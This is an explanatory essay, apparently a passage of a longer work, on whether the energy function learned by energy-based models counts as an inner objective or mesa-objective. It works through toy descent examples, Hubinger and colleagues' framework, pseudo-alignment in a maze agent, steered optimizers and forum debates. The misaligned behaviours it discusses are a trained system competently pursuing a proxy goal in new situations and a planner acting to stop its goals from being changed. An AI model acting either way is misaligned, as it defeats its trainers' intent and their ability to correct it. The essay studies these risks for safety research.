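# Whether a learned energy function counts as an inner objective

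## What are a learned energy function and an inner objective?

An energy-based model is a machine-learning system that chooses an answer by scoring candidates. It uses a function, now usually a neural network, that takes an input x and a possible answer y and returns a single number, the energy E(x, y). A low energy means that x and y fit together well. The function only scores candidates, so the system also needs a procedure that searches for a y with low energy.

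An inner objective is a criterion that a trained system uses internally to choose among its possible outputs. The term comes from AI safety research, where researchers worry that training may give a system a different criterion from the one it was trained on. A learned energy function seems to fit this definition closely, since the trained system computes a number and picks its output by making that number small. The idea of an inner objective was developed mainly for systems in which training produces both the criterion and the search that uses it, whereas in many energy-based models training produces only the criterion and a programmer writes the search.

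### Scoring answers and searching for them

*A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) defines energy as a measure of compatibility between variables. In one of its examples, x holds the pixels of an image and y is one of six labels, such as "animal" or "truck". A computer can calculate all six energies and choose the label with the lowest. Restoring a scratched photograph is harder because y ranges over every possible image, and there are too many to list. The system then needs an inference procedure, such as dynamic programming, simulated annealing or, where y is continuous and the energy is smooth, gradient descent. The procedure is often approximate, so the y it returns may not have the lowest energy.

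LeCun and colleagues distinguish the energy from the loss. Inference changes y to minimize the energy, while the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, stay fixed. Learning changes the weights to minimize the loss, which measures how well a whole energy function does on the training examples. For making predictions, a good energy function gives the correct answer a lower energy than any wrong answer. The size of the numbers matters much less, since energies come in arbitrary units.

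Twenty years on, Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, specify any energy-based model by three choices: the energy, the inference procedure and the learning method. They suggest building new algorithms by replacing one of these and keeping the others, which means that a learned energy need not belong to any particular search. Their own treatment is mostly probabilistic. It turns energies into probabilities by the formula

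p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) adds up exp(−E(x, y)) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities sum to one. Low energy then means high probability. But Dai and Du also let low energy stand for "desirable outcomes". In planning, costs go into the energy as they are and rewards go in with a minus sign. So the same mathematics can record how likely an answer is or how much somebody wants it, and the formula does not show which. Much of the trouble over whether an energy is a goal starts here.

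### Energy minimization, one step at a time

When y is a number or a list of numbers, the simplest search is gradient descent. It starts from some first guess and repeats the update

y ← y − α∇E(x, y)

The gradient ∇E(x, y), with respect to y, gives the direction in which the energy rises fastest and how steep the rise is. The minus sign makes the step go downhill, and the step size α scales it. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to predict text and images, starting from random noise. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) applies a noisy version of it to an internal state, which the network then decodes into the solution to a puzzle such as a Sudoku.

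In the simplest version of such a system, training supplies only E. Programmers write the starting point, the step size, the number of steps and the update rule, including its minus sign. But in some of their models, Gladstone and colleagues let training adjust the step size too, while in others they fix it by hand.

A toy example shows how much training and the programmer each contribute. The energy is E(x, y) = (y − wx)², with a single weight w that training has set to 2. For the input x = 1, the energy is (y − 2)², which is lowest at y = 2 and has gradient 2(y − 2). The programmer starts y at 0, sets the step size α to 0.25 and stops after three steps.

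| Step | y | Energy (y − 2)² | Gradient 2(y − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.0625 | −0.5 |

Each step halves the distance to 2, where the energy is lowest. Even here, the system returns 1.75 instead of 2 because the programmer stopped it early.

Other hand-written choices give different answers from the same energy. With α = 0.5, the first step reaches 2 exactly. With α = 1, the guess alternates between 0 and 4 forever, and the energy never drops below 4. If the programmer types a plus sign instead of a minus, then with α = 0.25 the guesses are −1, −2.5, −4.75 and so on, moving away from the minimum without limit.

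The same arithmetic works for every x. Starting from 0, the output after n steps is

y = 2x(1 − (1 − 2α)ⁿ)

which for α = 0.25 and n = 3 comes to 1.75x. Someone could delete the energy and the descent, put in one multiplication, and no user would notice. LeCun and colleagues make a related point about ordinary regression. If G(x) is any network that maps inputs straight to outputs, then ½‖G(x) − y‖² is a perfectly good energy function, and finding its minimum is trivial, because the minimum is G(x). So anyone can rewrite a feedforward network (one that computes its output in a fixed series of layers, with no search) as an energy with a search on top.

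Some energies can't be rewritten as a function from x to y, though. LeCun and colleagues give two examples. "Mouse" and "bird" complete the sentence fragment "the cat ate the" equally well, and most permitted values of x satisfy the constraint x² + y² = 1 with two different values of y. An energy can be low at both answers, but a function from x to y can return only one. When a system descends an energy, the answer it reaches depends partly on where it starts.

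### The vocabulary of learned optimization

The other half of the question comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They begin with what a system has to do to count as an optimizer. It has to search internally through a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or the like, looking for those that score high on an objective function, and that function has to be explicitly represented within the system. (High or low makes no difference, since minimizing E is the same as maximizing −E.)

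On this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search. The optimizer is the person who searched through possible designs until one held the water. The example comes from *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* by Filan, who gives Abram Demski at least half the credit for it. Hubinger and colleagues think most image classifiers are like the cap, because training has tuned them to make few errors but they do not search for anything themselves.

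In a 2021 interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained why an inner objective should be defined by what happens inside the system. Two models could behave identically on the training data even if one searches for outputs that meet some objective and the other uses a pile of heuristics. They may still act very differently in new situations, which are what a safety researcher cares about.

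Training is itself a search through possible settings of the weights. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the base optimizer carries out this search, and the base objective is the criterion it uses to select among systems. The base optimizer is usually some form of gradient descent, so an energy-based model that descends on y uses gradient descent twice, on the weights during training and on y each time it computes an answer.

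A base optimizer may find a system that is itself an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" to mean one level below instead of one above. A mesa-optimizer is a network that implements a certain kind of algorithm, and they warn against picturing a little agent hidden inside it. Its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to select among possible outputs. This is whatever objective the base optimizer happened to find that produced good results in training, and no programmer specifies it directly. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness but produced creatures who pursue other things and sometimes decide against having children. They do not expect the analogy to survive close inspection.

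The behavioral objective is looser: it is the objective a system appears to be optimizing, judging only by what it does. Formally, it is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method of inferring a reward function from behavior, would recover. Almost anything has a behavioral objective, even a brick or a bottle cap, though a bottle cap's is just to behave like a bottle cap. Hubinger guessed on AXRP that OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, ran mostly on heuristics and had no very coherent internal objective, although anyone watching would have said it was trying to win. The toy energy example shows a small gap of the same sort between behavior and internals. An observer who saw only the outputs would infer a preference for y = 1.75x, but the energy is lowest at y = 2x.

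Hubinger and colleagues use these terms to divide the alignment problem into outer alignment, which means closing the gap between what the programmers intend and the base objective, and inner alignment, which means closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective across different kinds of data, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree on past training data but not robustly beyond it.

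Their example of pseudo-alignment is an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The base objective pays 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In training every door happens to be red, so an objective that pays 1 for reaching something red would earn exactly the same score. Then someone puts the agent in a maze where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors. It may go to the blue door. It may also walk, with undiminished skill at mazes, to a red object. In that second case its capabilities have carried over to the new maze and its objective has not. (It may also simply get lost, which is an ordinary failure and tells nobody much about objectives.)

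### Where the two ideas meet

Much of an energy-based model can be described in these terms. The process that adjusts the weights is the base optimizer, and the loss is the base objective. LeCun and colleagues distinguished the energy from the loss thirteen years before Hubinger and colleagues distinguished the mesa-objective from the base objective, and the two distinctions are similar. In both, training selects the system by one criterion, and the system selects its outputs by another. An energy-based model that runs gradient descent on y also has an explicit score and an explicit search, and no one can confidently say the same of most neural networks.

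Mesa-optimization occurs when the base optimizer finds an optimizer. With a learned energy function, the base optimizer finds only the objective, and programmers write the search. People disagree about whether the definition covers a hand-written search. The broader term "inner objective" avoids that disagreement because it covers any criterion used inside a trained system to choose outputs, whoever wrote the search.

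An energy-based model's objective, whatever kind of objective it is, depends on both the learned energy function E and a few lines of code that training doesn't change. On AXRP, Filan asked Hubinger a trick question about a badly written maze program that finds the shortest path. Its variable my_utility holds the length of a path, and its variable my_maximizer holds a function that minimizes. Hubinger answered that the program's objective is the negative of what the variable name suggests, because the objective depends on what the program does with the score. The same applies to an energy. In the toy case, the plus sign reversed what the system did with E without changing E itself.

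There are three ways to read the energy in such a system, and they lead to different expectations about how it will behave.

One can take the energy E to be a goal that the system as a whole pursues. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer's behavior under unfamiliar conditions to follow the mesa-objective more robustly than the base objective, because the system computes its behavior directly from the mesa-objective. If the same holds for energies, then where E and the loss favor different outputs, the system should competently produce the outputs that E favors. For example, suppose an energy over paths through a maze is trained on red doors and ends up low for any path that ends at something red. Giving the search more steps should then make the paths better at reaching red things, even as they get worse at reaching doors.

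The energy might instead be a scoring heuristic, an estimate that guides a search toward something defined by a different standard. Hubinger and colleagues describe the best chess programs of their day as hard-coded tree search "with learned heuristics", and the rules of chess, not those heuristics, determine who wins. If the energy is an estimate, it will have errors, and a search for the lowest score will tend to pick answers whose scores are too low. Searching harder should therefore sometimes make answers worse, but in scattered ways that don't add up to a rival aim, and the problem should ease as the estimate improves. The goal reading also allows for low-energy answers that are bad by the base objective, but on that reading the bad answers would tend toward a common aim.

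Alternatively, the energy may be only a way of writing a feedforward computation. Three steps of descent use the same weights three times, and a network with three matching blocks of layers could do the same arithmetic and be described without an energy function. In that case, training has shaped a path from the starting point to the output, and the values of E away from that path need not mean anything. If this is right, a system that has only run on one schedule should do badly when the number of steps, the step size or the starting point changes, even if the change would help an ordinary minimizer reach a lower energy. Chen and colleagues evidently take this possibility seriously, because they randomly vary the number of steps and the step size during training to keep the energy from relying on a single descent schedule.

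## Does the definition of a mesa-optimizer cover a hand-written optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues do not say outright whether a hand-written optimizer can be a mesa-optimizer, and their paper contains evidence for both answers. A system that descends a learned energy function easily meets their definition of an optimizer, since it searches through possible outputs using an explicit score. To be a mesa-optimizer, it must also have been found by a base optimizer, and it is unclear what "found" means when programmers wrote the search before training began.

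### What Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019

Taken literally, the condition that the base optimizer finds an optimizer is easy to meet. Training searches through possible settings of the weights, and every setting, combined with the hand-written descent, makes an optimizer, so the base optimizer can't find anything else. But Hubinger and colleagues also say that in mesa-optimization the model ends up optimizing "because it is instrumentally useful for solving the given task". That doesn't describe an energy-based model, which optimizes because a programmer wrote the descent loop and would run that loop even on a task where it didn't help.

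The answer also depends on whether "the model" includes the search loop. The trained network in an energy-based system only takes x and y and returns a number, so it isn't an optimizer on its own. But the network together with the loop that calls it searches every time it runs. Hubinger and colleagues' warning against picturing a little agent inside the network may be a reason to judge the whole system at once, although they were thinking of networks in which any search loop would also be in the weights.

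Hubinger and colleagues discuss two real systems with built-in search. TreeQN, a reinforcement learning agent, runs a tree search over a learned representation of its surroundings to estimate how much reward each action will lead to. They use it as a concrete example of what a neural network optimizer might look like, and they call it an optimizer "by design". Universal Planning Networks are closer to energy minimization, because they run gradient descent as part of computing an answer. Hubinger and colleagues call them a learned system that performs optimization, but add that the optimization is "built-in". In both cases they then imagine a similar system in which training also finds the search, and they cite experiments in which recurrent networks (networks that pass information from one step to the next) learned optimization algorithms. They don't call either TreeQN or Universal Planning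 Networks a mesa-optimizer.

The remarks in "Risks from Learned Optimization" about the state of the field in 2019 also suggest that a hand-written search doesn't make a system a mesa-optimizer. The paper predicts mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than any that then existed, and says that producing it sooner would probably take an artificial setup designed for the purpose. It describes research on networks that learn to run their own reinforcement learning algorithm as the closest existing work. Yet TreeQN and Universal Planning Networks already existed, as did chess programs that combined a hand-written tree search with learned heuristics. If a built-in search were enough, mesa-optimizers would already have been common, and these remarks would make little sense. The paper is nearly explicit about this when it discusses chess. It says that a plain network that played well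 would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, "producing a mesa-optimizer", but it doesn't use that term for the programs whose tree search people had written.

The paper has two passages on what Hubinger and colleagues call hard-coded optimization, where the learned part supplies only the objective. In the passage on what makes mesa-optimizers more or less likely, they suggest that building in a strong search might reduce the benefit of a mesa-optimizer, since the system would have less need for other optimization. This suggestion only makes sense if the built-in search isn't already mesa-optimization.

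The passage on inner alignment uses "mesa-optimizer" and "mesa-objective" differently. Hubinger and colleagues write that hard-coding might prevent some kinds of pseudo-alignment, "since it may allow one to directly specify or train the mesa ...". Their example joins a model trained to predict the base objective to a powerful hard-coded optimizer, and they describe training "the mesa-optimizer" to make those predictions. By their earlier definition, programmers don't specify a mesa-objective directly, so a directly specified mesa-objective contradicts that definition unless the word now covers any objective that an inner search uses. The same paragraph opens by repeating that hard-coding could remove incentives for mesa-optimization, so this looks more like a slip than a considered change of meaning. It is a natural slip, because there was no other word for the objective of a built-in search.

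Their mathematical summary fits the wider meaning surprisingly well. Writing θ for the network's weights, π for a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) and 𝔼 for an average, they put the relation between the two objectives like this:

θ* = argmax over θ of 𝔼[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of 𝔼[O_mesa(π | θ)]

The first half describes training, which picks the weights whose resulting policy does best on the base objective. The second half describes the trained system, which picks the policy that does best on the objective in its weights. If an output y replaces the policy and −E replaces O_mesa, the second half becomes

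y_θ(x) = argmin over y of E_θ(x, y)

and that is an energy-based model. The weights appear only in the objective. The search has no weights in it at all, since Hubinger and colleagues assume for simplicity that it always finds the best policy. In a network that had learned its own search, θ would shape the search as well as the score:

y_θ(x) = Search_θ(E_θ, x)

With a hand-written search, the subscript on "Search" disappears, so the formula describes an idealized energy minimizer more exactly than it describes the networks it was written for. This matters little, because perfect search is only a simplifying assumption. But the paper also concludes from the formula that training selects weights for the behavior they produce, regardless of the objective they encode. That applies just as well to an energy function trained only through its final outputs.

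### The exchange in the comments

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues also published the paper as a series of posts on the Alignment Forum. A reader of the second post quoted the passage on hard-coded optimization and asked how hard-coding helped, given that the risk comes from a misaligned inner objective. The reply was that the passage claimed only that hard-coding might prevent mesa-optimization, not that it would make a mesa-optimizer more aligned. The reader, who had expected that only the objective had to be learned, then asked whether mesa-optimization really required the optimization algorithm to be learned too.

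Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, replied. The question probably came from Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, since the page that collects Mikulik's posts, *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, shows that Shah thanked him for the reply.

Mikulik didn't answer this directly, but his wording suggests that he wasn't counting the built-in search as mesa-optimization. He wrote that the main benefit of hard-coding was more access to the learned objective and more control over it, provided that no mesa-optimization was happening "in addition to the hardcoded optimisation". He contrasted this with a learned search, asking which weights of an enormous recurrent network would represent the objective. In a footnote, he considered a system that learns how to optimize while its designers keep track of the objective, and said he would class it with hard-coded optimization. So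 in that discussion he distinguished systems by whether people can locate the objective, and in an energy-based model they can.

The flat statement that hard-coded systems "aren't mesa-optimizers" answered a different question in another branch of the thread. A commenter there, quite possibly Shah again, was discussing systems that reason about other optimizers, such as humans, and might then reuse the same machinery to make their own plans. The commenter objected that such a system seems to contain an optimizer without being one. Somebody writing as one of the paper's authors replied that all of the machinery would be learned and that the paper discussed hard-coded optimization only briefly. They added that the interesting case is a learned algorithm that does its own optimization and could reuse it for prediction, or the other way round.

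The comment is offhand and not a definition, but it agrees with most of the paper, and Hubinger and colleagues very likely had the narrow meaning in mind. The remark about reuse also describes a real difference between the systems. In a simple energy-based model, the network that computes E cannot call the descent loop to work out something else. A network that had learned a general search procedure might be able to use it for many purposes, including some that never came up in training.

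Mikulik's proviso raises a further complication because one system may contain both kinds of search. Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter discussed AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go using a learned network and a hand-written tree search. The commenter believed that the network alone would still play at about the level of an International Master, and suspected that it already did some searching internally. A large energy network might likewise run its own search to compute the single number E(x, y). That search would be mesa-optimization by anyone's definition, whatever the outer loop was doing.

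### Steered optimizers

In *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, Byrnes (2020) keeps the narrow meaning of "mesa-optimizer", which excludes built-in search. He describes a different kind of system, in which programmers write the planner, and argues that it still has an inner alignment problem.

A steered optimizer has two layers. The inner layer is a hand-written algorithm that learns about the world, makes plans and acts on them. The base layer monitors it in real time and tries to steer it toward the right target, through hooks that the programmers put into the inner layer's code. In the simplest version, the base layer calculates a reward, and the inner layer learns to predict what brings the reward about, adopts that as a goal and plans to get more of it. Byrnes uses "inner alignment" to mean agreement between the inner layer's eventual goals and the base layer's reward formula,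 and "outer alignment" to mean agreement between that formula and what the programmers want.

Byrnes thinks programmers who can write a whole planner may still be unable to write in its goal, because the easiest way to build such a planner is to let it form its own picture of the world from scratch. If they want it to make paperclips, the source code will contain no concept of a paperclip. The ​concept appears only after the system has been running for a while, and by then the programmers can't easily read what it has learned.

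He compares steered optimizers with mesa-optimizers property by property. The columns for those two in the table below follow his comparison, except that the entries on when the objective changes are inferred from his description. The last column covers the same properties for an energy minimizer.

| Property | Mesa-optimizer | Steered optimizer | Energy minimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Runs the inner algorithm, scores it and changes it by gradient descent | Watches the inner algorithm run and sends it rewards or other signals | Computes a loss and changes the weights of E by gradient descent |
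| Source of the inner search | Training | Programmers | Programmers |
| Readability | Inscrutable throughout | Simple at first, then less and less readable as it learns | The loop stays readable, but the network that computes E may not be |
| Inner objective | May not exist, and nobody knows what it is if it does | Exists, but nobody knows what it is at a given moment | Anyone can compute E, but people may disagree about what it measures |
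| When the objective changes | Between runs, during training | While the system is running | During training, and not while it answers |
| Training episodes | Probably millions | One, or a few | Usually many examples |
| Did it exist in 2020? | "Not really", according to Byrnes | None that Byrnes could think of | Yes |

People write an energy minimizer's search by hand, as they do for a steered optimizer, but it gets its objective the way a mesa-optimizer does. That difference affects how much of Byrnes's argument applies to energy minimizers, but his central claim still holds that hand-writing the search doesn't guarantee that a learned objective matches the one people trained it on. He supports this claim with reasoning and an analogy, not an experiment, but the reasoning depends on little more than the system having to learn or infer its objective from signals.

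Byrnes's examples of failure carry over less well. He thinks the human brain is a steered optimizer, in which older parts of the brain send signals that give the neocortex its goals. For example, a person tries a new food, finds that it tastes wonderful, and then plans to get it again. His prototype of an inner alignment failure is a person who refuses to try a drug for fear of becoming addicted. He imagines an alien who designed the brain so that people would take the drug, and who built in a mechanism that makes the drug a goal as soon as the brain detects it. A person who understands the mechanism can avoid the drug and defeat the design. This kind of failure requires a planner that knows something about how its own goals change and can act to prevent the change. An energy minimizer that fills in Sudoku grids can still have the wrong E, but it can't fail in this way, because its weights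 are fixed while it works and it doesn't plan anything about its own training.

When commenter Thomas Kwa questioned how a term from the 2019 paper applied to steered optimizers, Byrnes replied that discussing steered optimizers directly was probably more productive than arguing over the best analogy. The same approach makes sense for energy minimizers, at least where the analogy no longer holds.

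### How the word spread

The narrow meaning didn't last, partly because it was hard to use. *Risks from Learned Optimization* itself acknowledges that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, so it would be hard to tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimizer. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* similarly says that whether a network counts depends on whether one can classify what it does as optimization, planning or search with an objective, which is very hard to settle for most networks.

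*Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald et al., 2023) uses "mesa-optimization" for a process inside a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. The process sets up a learning problem from the text or numbers the transformer has just read, then solves it by optimization. Von Oswald and colleagues analyzed transformers trained on simple sequence tasks and reported finding gradient-based algorithms of this kind. Because training produced those algorithms, this part of their work stays fairly close to the 2019 definition, although the objective is a small regression problem about the current sequence and doesn't much resemble a goal that somebody might worry about.

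They then proposed a "mesa-layer", a network component that solves such a regression problem explicitly. The 2025 paper *MesaNet*, also led by von Oswald, develops the layer for language models with around a billion parameters and solves the problem with the conjugate gradient method, a standard numerical procedure. Training shapes the data that go into the regression, but programmers wrote the optimizer and the general form of the objective. Under the narrow meaning, then, the mesa-layer isn't a mesa-optimizer, despite its name. In this literature "mesa" has come to mean roughly that the optimization happens inside the model, and that meaning would cover most energy minimizers without any argument.

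### Two accounts of inner alignment

Alignment researchers were arguing over whether search was the right thing to worry about, and Mikulik and Hubinger, who had written the definition of a mesa-optimizer together, were using it differently. Mikulik separated two claims that the 2019 paper had combined. He was happy to drop the claim that trained systems are well described as optimizers. The main claim, which he labelled "Mesa≠Base", was that a system's own goals generally differ from the reward it was trained on, however one describes those goals. For him, inner alignment is the problem of closing that gap. Hubinger told Mikulik that by "mesa-optimizer" he definitely meant something "mechanistically implementing search", and that he probably wouldn't count a bag of heuristics unless the heuristics were guiding a planning process.

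Shah sorted the possible worries by how much they assume. The most general is that a system may behave badly in new situations. A more specific worry is that its bad behavior makes it sensible to call it goal-directed, with a goal that differs from the base objective. The most specific is that the system contains an explicit search algorithm, an explicit model of the world and an explicit utility function (a score for how good each outcome is). Shah thought most readers of the 2019 paper came away with the most specific worry, and wished they would worry about goal-directed behavior, whatever mechanism produced it. Mikulik basically agreed, and admitted that he usually used "mesa-optimiser" in this broader sense, though strictly speaking this was "sinful".

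Energy minimizers fit awkwardly into this scheme because they can meet much of Shah's most specific description without clearly meeting the more general one. For example, a Sudoku solver that descends an energy has an explicit search and an explicit score, but it has no real model of the world, and whether its behavior is goal-directed in any interesting sense is the point in dispute.

The same discussions also covered the opposite case, a learned system that does no search. Matthew Barnett proposed testing for misalignment with an agent in a maze that contains keys and chests. He argued that if an agent trained to open chests behaved like one hard-coded to collect keys, that would be striking evidence of misalignment. A small feedforward network could produce this behavior by heading for the nearest key, without any internal search. Shah didn't see why it mattered whether the agent was searching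 internally, because the argument for risk applies to any system whose capabilities carry over to new situations when its objective does not. Mikulik answered that he hadn't meant to imply that mesa-optimization in particular was what mattered. He wrote that the test would be a good demonstration of an inner alignment failure, but that such a failure isn't automatically an example of a mesa-optimizer.

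This leaves two accounts of inner alignment. The objective-focused account concerns whether the criterion used inside a system matches the base objective, and the generalization-focused account concerns whether the system stays competent in new situations while doing the wrong thing. Hubinger was giving the objective-focused account when he spoke on AXRP of aligning a model's "actual objective" with the loss function. Barnett pointed out that if an ordinary network isn't really an optimizer, looking inside it for an explicit objective may turn up nothing. In an energy-based model, the search always finds an explicit score, E, which makes energy minimizers look easy to study on the objective-focused account. The danger is that people take E for the objective without checking that it behaves like one.

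The generalization-focused account is about how the whole system behaves on unfamiliar inputs, including the effects of the step size and the stopping point, so it makes no difference whether E counts as a mesa-objective. This avoids the difficulty over definitions but gives less guidance about where to look for a problem before it shows up in behavior.

### Where the dispute is only about words

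Suppose programmers write a descent loop and train an energy function E for it, while a large recurrent network learns exactly the same loop and the same E through ordinary training. The two systems do the same arithmetic on every input. Hubinger and colleagues judge whether a system is an optimizer by the algorithm it runs, and identify a mesa-optimizer's objective by its internal workings, so both systems are optimizers with the same objective. With their weights fixed, they will also make the same mistakes in every new situation. The narrow definition calls only the recurrent network a mesa-optimizer, because training produced its loop. For anyone who wants to predict how the finished system will behave, that part of the dispute is about terminology.

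The question is less a matter of wording for anyone who wants to know what training is likely to produce. Hubinger and colleagues had two safety concerns, that optimization might occur when nobody intended it and that it might aim at the wrong objective. A hand-written loop doesn't raise the first concern, because somebody intended it, although a search hidden inside the energy network still could. The second concern arises wherever training supplies the objective, whoever wrote the search. If training continued, gradient descent could alter both the search and the objective in the recurrent network, but only E in the system with the hand-written loop, unless the programmers had made parts of the loop trainable too.

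Choosing a definition also leaves some factual questions open: whether the energy network does any searching of its own, whether anything else in the system can reuse the loop, and whether lowering E on unfamiliar inputs produces a consistent kind of answer or scattered errors. We can't conclude that an energy minimizer has no inner alignment problem just because it isn't called a mesa-optimizer, or that it pursues a goal just because it has an explicit objective and an explicit search. Either conclusion requires examining what training made E measure.

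## How does training shape what the energy means?

What a learned energy measures depends on which of its features the training loss uses. A loss may use the energy's value at particular answers, the difference in energy between two answers, or only the answer that the search finally returns. The loss does not determine the other features, which depend on the network's design, its starting weights and the path the base optimizer took. Two systems with the same kind of network and the same descent loop can therefore have energies that measure different things.

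### Contrastive training

Contrastive training lowers the energy of right answers and raises the energy of wrong ones. *Structured Prediction Energy Networks* (Belanger and McCallum, 2015) used it for problems whose answer is a list of yes-or-no labels, such as the tags that fit a document. The network gives a single energy to the whole list, so it can learn that two labels rarely occur together. Each label may take any value between 0 and 1 during the search for a low-energy list, which makes gradient descent possible.

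Each training step begins with a search for a troublesome wrong answer, one that has a low energy in spite of many errors. The loss then compares it with the right answer:

loss = max(0, Δ + E(x, y_right) − E(x, y_wrong))

Here Δ measures how bad the wrong answer is, for instance by counting its incorrect labels. Suppose the right answer has an energy of 3 and a wrong answer with two errors has an energy of 4. The required gap is 2 and the actual gap is 1, so the loss is 1, and gradient descent on the weights lowers the right answer's energy and raises the wrong answer's. Once the gap reaches 2, the loss is zero and this pair of answers has no further effect on training.

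Contrastive training fixes the order of answers by energy and the minimum gaps between them, but not the energy values themselves. Energies of 0 and 2 satisfy the loss just as well as energies of 100 and 102, so nobody could tell from a single energy how good an answer is.

Even the order of the energies is reliable only among answers that the search reached during training. If gradient descent misses a wrong answer with a very low energy, that answer never enters the loss and its energy stays low. Belanger and McCallum treat this as a possible advantage, since errors that the search never reaches don't harm its predictions. But this holds only if the search stays the same. A stronger search, or one that starts somewhere else, might find the answers that training never corrected. *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks* (Belanger, Yang and McCallum, 2017) reports that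 the method also became unreliable in training on harder problems, for much the same reason. Gladstone and colleagues avoid the method because the number of wrong answers whose energy must be raised grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in y.

### Direct training on a quality score

A programmer can give the energy a definite meaning by training its values. *Deep Value Networks Learn to Evaluate and Iteratively Refine Structured Outputs* (Gygli, Norouzi and Angelova, 2017) does this for tasks such as marking which pixels of a photograph belong to a horse. The network takes a photograph and a candidate mask (a guess at the horse's pixels) and predicts a score for how good the mask is. Higher scores are better, so the energy is the negative of the score.

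Quality is measured as intersection over union, the number of pixels that the candidate shares with the correct mask divided by the number that appear in either. If the correct mask has four pixels and the candidate has three, two of them correct, the quality is 2/5, or 0.4. In training, a program generates a candidate, computes its true quality and adjusts the network's weights to move the prediction toward that value. The network should therefore output 0.4 for this mask, and the loss penalizes both 0.3 and 0.5. To produce a mask for a new photograph, the system starts with an empty mask and changes it by gradient ascent to increase its predicted quality.

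The loss still covers only the candidates generated for training. Gygli and colleagues compared several ways of generating them, always including masks that the system's own search produced. Adding the correct masks gave an average quality of 76.7% on test photographs. Adding random masks, drawn more often from near the correct one, gave 80.8%. The best result, 81.6%, came from adding masks that a second search chose because the network's predictions for them were much too high or too low. The form of the loss was the same each time, so the 4.9-point difference between the lowest and highest results came from the choice of masks.

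Deep value networks also did better than Belanger and McCallum's contrastive networks, which had the same architecture, on two sets of text-tagging problems, scoring 44.7 against 42.2 on one and 37.1 against 34.4 on the other on a standard accuracy measure. But an ordinary feedforward network was better at labelling the parts of faces, scoring 95.36% against the deep value network's 92.44%. These scores measure the quality of the answers, and a method can improve that without making the energy more meaningful, or the reverse.

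In their 2019 paper on learned optimization, Hubinger and colleagues observe that training an inner objective to predict the base objective favors good predictions even where a bad prediction would have produced good behavior. They add that the prediction remains underdetermined on unfamiliar data. Gygli and colleagues provide a small illustration. They averaged their training photographs, added noise, and ran the search on the result. The search produced the silhouette of a horse, though they report that the noisy images contained none. They take this as evidence that the network had learned what horses look like, which seems right. A high score therefore reflects partly how well a mask fits the photograph and partly how much it resembles a horse. Because the training photographs were all of horses, the loss did little to separate the two.

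### Unrolled training

Unrolled training evaluates the energy by the answer it leads to. The system starts from a first guess y₀ and takes N steps of gradient descent on the energy to reach a final guess y_N, which a loss J(y_N, y*) compares with the right answer y*. Because each step is ordinary arithmetic, the base optimizer can trace the error back through all N steps, compute how a small change in each weight would have altered y_N, and adjust the weights accordingly.

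This loss does not include the value of E. The search uses only the gradient of E at the points it visits. Adding a different constant to the energy for each input x would leave every guess and every loss unchanged, because the constants would not affect the gradient.

Gladstone and colleagues report that their Energy-Based Transformers, in which a transformer computes the energy, assigned lower energy to easily predicted words such as "the" and "but" than to harder ones such as "fox", and lower energy to ordinary text than to random text. They interpret this as a measure of uncertainty that the model learned without supervision, and they describe energy as essentially a negative log-probability, up to a constant. The correlation may well be real, but the loss doesn't require it, because comparing energies between two inputs depends on the constants that the loss leaves free. One possible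 cause is that a confident prediction lies further from the random starting guess, so the descent to it has to be steeper and ends lower. If so, the energy would partly reflect the distance between the starting guess and the prediction.

Unrolled training fits the two-level formula of Hubinger and colleagues closely, except that the formula assumes a perfect inner search. If the search always found the lowest energy, a minimum in the wrong place would produce a wrong answer, and the loss would correct the energy. A search that stops after a few steps never reaches the minimum, so training may not correct a misplaced one.

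Belanger and colleagues introduced unrolled training to structured prediction energy networks because the contrastive method relied on exact minimization, which they couldn't do. In some experiments they took only three gradient steps. They concede that with so few "we lose the contract" that the system is minimizing the energy, but they accept this if the predictions are accurate. When they removed noise from depth images, three steps worked better than twenty, which often made the images too smooth. They also found it important to use the same number of steps in training and in use. They saw this as an advantage, since the method provides an energy tuned to one particular search procedure. Still, they declined to replace gradient descent with a learned update rule, partly because that would have weakened the energy's meaning.

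### A minimum in the wrong place

A parabola shows how far the energy and the right answer can come apart. Let

E(y) = (a/2)(y − m)²

where training chooses both the position m of the lowest point and the steepness a. The right answer is 1, the search starts at 0, and it takes two steps. The gradient is a(y − m), so each step multiplies the distance from m by (1 − αa). After n steps from a start y₀,

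yₙ = m + (1 − αa)ⁿ(y₀ − m)

With αa = 0.5 and y₀ = 0, two steps leave a quarter of the original distance to m, so the output is 0.75m. The output is 1 only if m is 4/3. The guesses are then 0, 2/3 and 1, and the training loss is zero.

Yet the energy is lowest at 4/3, where it is 0, and at the right answer it is a/18. Every answer between 1 and 5/3 has a lower energy than the right one. The system gives the right answer only because it stops after two steps. A third step would move the output to 7/6, and with many more it would settle at 4/3.

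Plenty of other energies give the same output after two steps:

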